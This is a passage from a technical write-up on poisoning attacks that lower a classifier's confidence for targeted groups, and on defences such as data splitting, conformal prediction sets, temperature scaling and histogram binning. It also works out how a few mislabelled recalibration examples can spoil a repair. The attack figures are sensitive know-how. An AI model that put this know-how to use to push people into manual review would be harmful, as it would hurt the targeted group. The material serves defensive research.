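The attacker's objective can be any measure of the trained model that fits the optimisation framework. The paper uses the number of test errors as its example. A calibration measure could in principle replace it, but ECE would be awkward because the sigmoid and softmax functions contain exponentials, which the framework cannot express exactly. The number of abstentions would be easier to use. In a two-class model, confidence is below 0.90 exactly when the logit is between −2.20 and 2.20, so the optimisation could count inputs in that range much as it counts errors. It would then find the largest number of ordinary cases that an attacker could push into manual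 review.

The training loss is a bigger obstacle. Sosnin and colleagues use hinge loss, which ignores an example once the model classifies it correctly by a fixed margin. A model trained this way doesn't produce meaningful probabilities, and the usual cross-entropy loss brings the exponentials back into every training step.

Some of the same researchers previously developed faster methods that calculate a range containing every set of weights the attacker could produce. These methods could bound confidence quite directly, because a range of weights gives a range of logits and therefore a range of confidences for each test input. The ranges may be too wide to be useful, a weakness that exact certification is meant to avoid.

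### Splitting the data

Sosnin and colleagues also mention defences that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and combine the results. Such defences usually guarantee the majority answer, but the same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose a developer trains k models and averages their probabilities. If the attacker controls m training examples, at most m models see any poison, and each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the average can change by at most

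$$\frac{m}{k}$$

With 100 models and five poisoned examples, no input's confidence can move by more than 5 percentage points. This is stronger than the earlier limit on flexible models, which allowed large shifts for small groups. But the limit quickly becomes useless as the number of poisoned examples grows. If 1% of 50,000 training images are poisoned, the attacker's 500 examples are enough to reach all 100 models. Each model also learns from only 500 images, which lowers accuracy. Averaging changes confidence even without an attack, so the developer would have to recalibrate the result.

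Splitting can also protect conformal prediction sets, the sets of possible labels that Li and colleagues attacked. The developer divides the calibration set into, say, five parts, computes a threshold from each, and keeps the labels that appear in at least three of the five resulting sets. If poison reaches only two parts, it can't add a label that all three clean sets reject or remove one that all three accept.

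This method weakens the coverage guarantee. If each clean set misses the true label 10% of the time, the five sets average 0.5 misses per input. At least three can therefore miss it on at most a sixth of inputs, so the guaranteed coverage is 83% instead of 90%. Actual coverage would probably be closer to 90%, since all five thresholds apply to the same model's scores. The method doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence, because prediction sets can contain the right label at the promised rate even when the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The developer would also have to split the training data to guard against poison in it.

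### What recalibration can undo

Once a developer knows that a model is miscalibrated, the easiest repair is to recalibrate it on clean labelled data. This works well if the attack has multiplied every logit by about the same factor, because dividing the logits by a single temperature reverses the change.

Recalibrating with one temperature does little to improve abstention if a system always refers a fixed share of its cases. Rabanser compares a model's accuracy at each level of coverage (the share of cases it answers itself) with that of a perfect ranking, in which the model answers all the cases it would get right before any it would get wrong. For a small network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.008, but the average shortfall from the perfect ranking fell only from 0.086 to 0.085. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged, so the system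 still refers nearly the same people, including any group that an attack has pushed to the bottom of the ranking.

A single temperature cannot repair a targeted group's confidence either. Suppose a two-class model is right 95% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its inputs, but reports a confidence of only 0.55 for them. Restoring 0.95 would take a temperature of about 0.07, which would also raise a well-calibrated confidence of 0.70 for someone outside the group to 0.99999. A developer who fits the temperature to the whole population will get a value close to 1, and the group's confidence will barely change.

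Histogram binning, which sets each bin's confidence to its accuracy, can do better if the group makes up most of a bin. Adding the bin errors reported for Mirage to the target confidences gives a rough estimate of how much histogram binning would repair each model.

| Dataset | Group's target confidence | After binning (estimate) | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.43 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
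| CIFAR-100 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| UTKFace | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Credit | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Adult | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Binning does most of the job for the willows but much less for the borrowers in Credit, who share their bin with many genuinely doubtful cases. With an abstention threshold of 0.90, both groups would still go to manual review. (Rabanser lists histogram binning among the methods that keep cases in the same order. This holds only if accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and Mirage can create a low-confidence bin with high accuracy.)

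A developer who knows which group is affected can recalibrate the model separately for that group, and 100 clean examples are enough to correct the group's average confidence to within a few points. Restoring the differences between individuals is harder. Under the formula given earlier for Mirage, with e = 0.10, two inputs with true probabilities of 0.70 and 0.95 get confidences of 0.520 and 0.545. Small errors in training could easily obscure this difference of 2.5 points. If they do, the only remedy is to retrain the model.

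All these repairs assume that the person making them wants a calibrated model, so they can help a developer who has trained on poisoned data. When the model's owner is the attacker, a regulator can demand a repair but then has to audit the new model too.

### Poisoning the recalibration set

An attacker who can poison the recalibration set needs very few examples to spoil a repair. Fitting a temperature T by minimising negative log-likelihood is equivalent to fitting the one-weight model in the theory section, with the logit as the input and 1/T as the weight. Lowering confidence is therefore again much easier than raising it.

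Suppose a two-class model reports a confidence of 0.90 on each of 500 clean recalibration examples and is right on 450 of them, so the best temperature is 1. An attacker then adds three mislabelled examples on which the model is extremely sure of the correct answer, with a logit of 20. The best temperature rises to about 1.29, and confidence on ordinary inputs falls from 0.90 to about 0.845. If the mislabelled examples instead had a logit of 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.90, the attacker would need about 32 of them for the same effect.

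Raising confidence takes much more work than lowering it. To reach 0.95, the attacker would have to add about 260 correctly labelled examples, even with the best choice of logit. An attacker who can change existing labels would only have to relabel 25 of the model's 50 mistakes to match its answers.

Comparing accuracy on the recalibration set with accuracy elsewhere would expose a crude attack. But three bad labels among 503 lower measured accuracy by only about half a percentage point, which is less than half its standard error. A better defence is to limit how much any one example can affect the temperature. For instance, the developer could choose the temperature at which mean confidence equals measured accuracy. The three examples would then lower ordinary confidence only to about 0.894. This rule matches confidence to accuracy only on average, so the developer would still need to check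 calibration within bins and groups.

The developer should keep the recalibration set separate from the auditor's reference set. If both contain the same poisoned examples, a model whose temperature was fitted to them will appear well calibrated.
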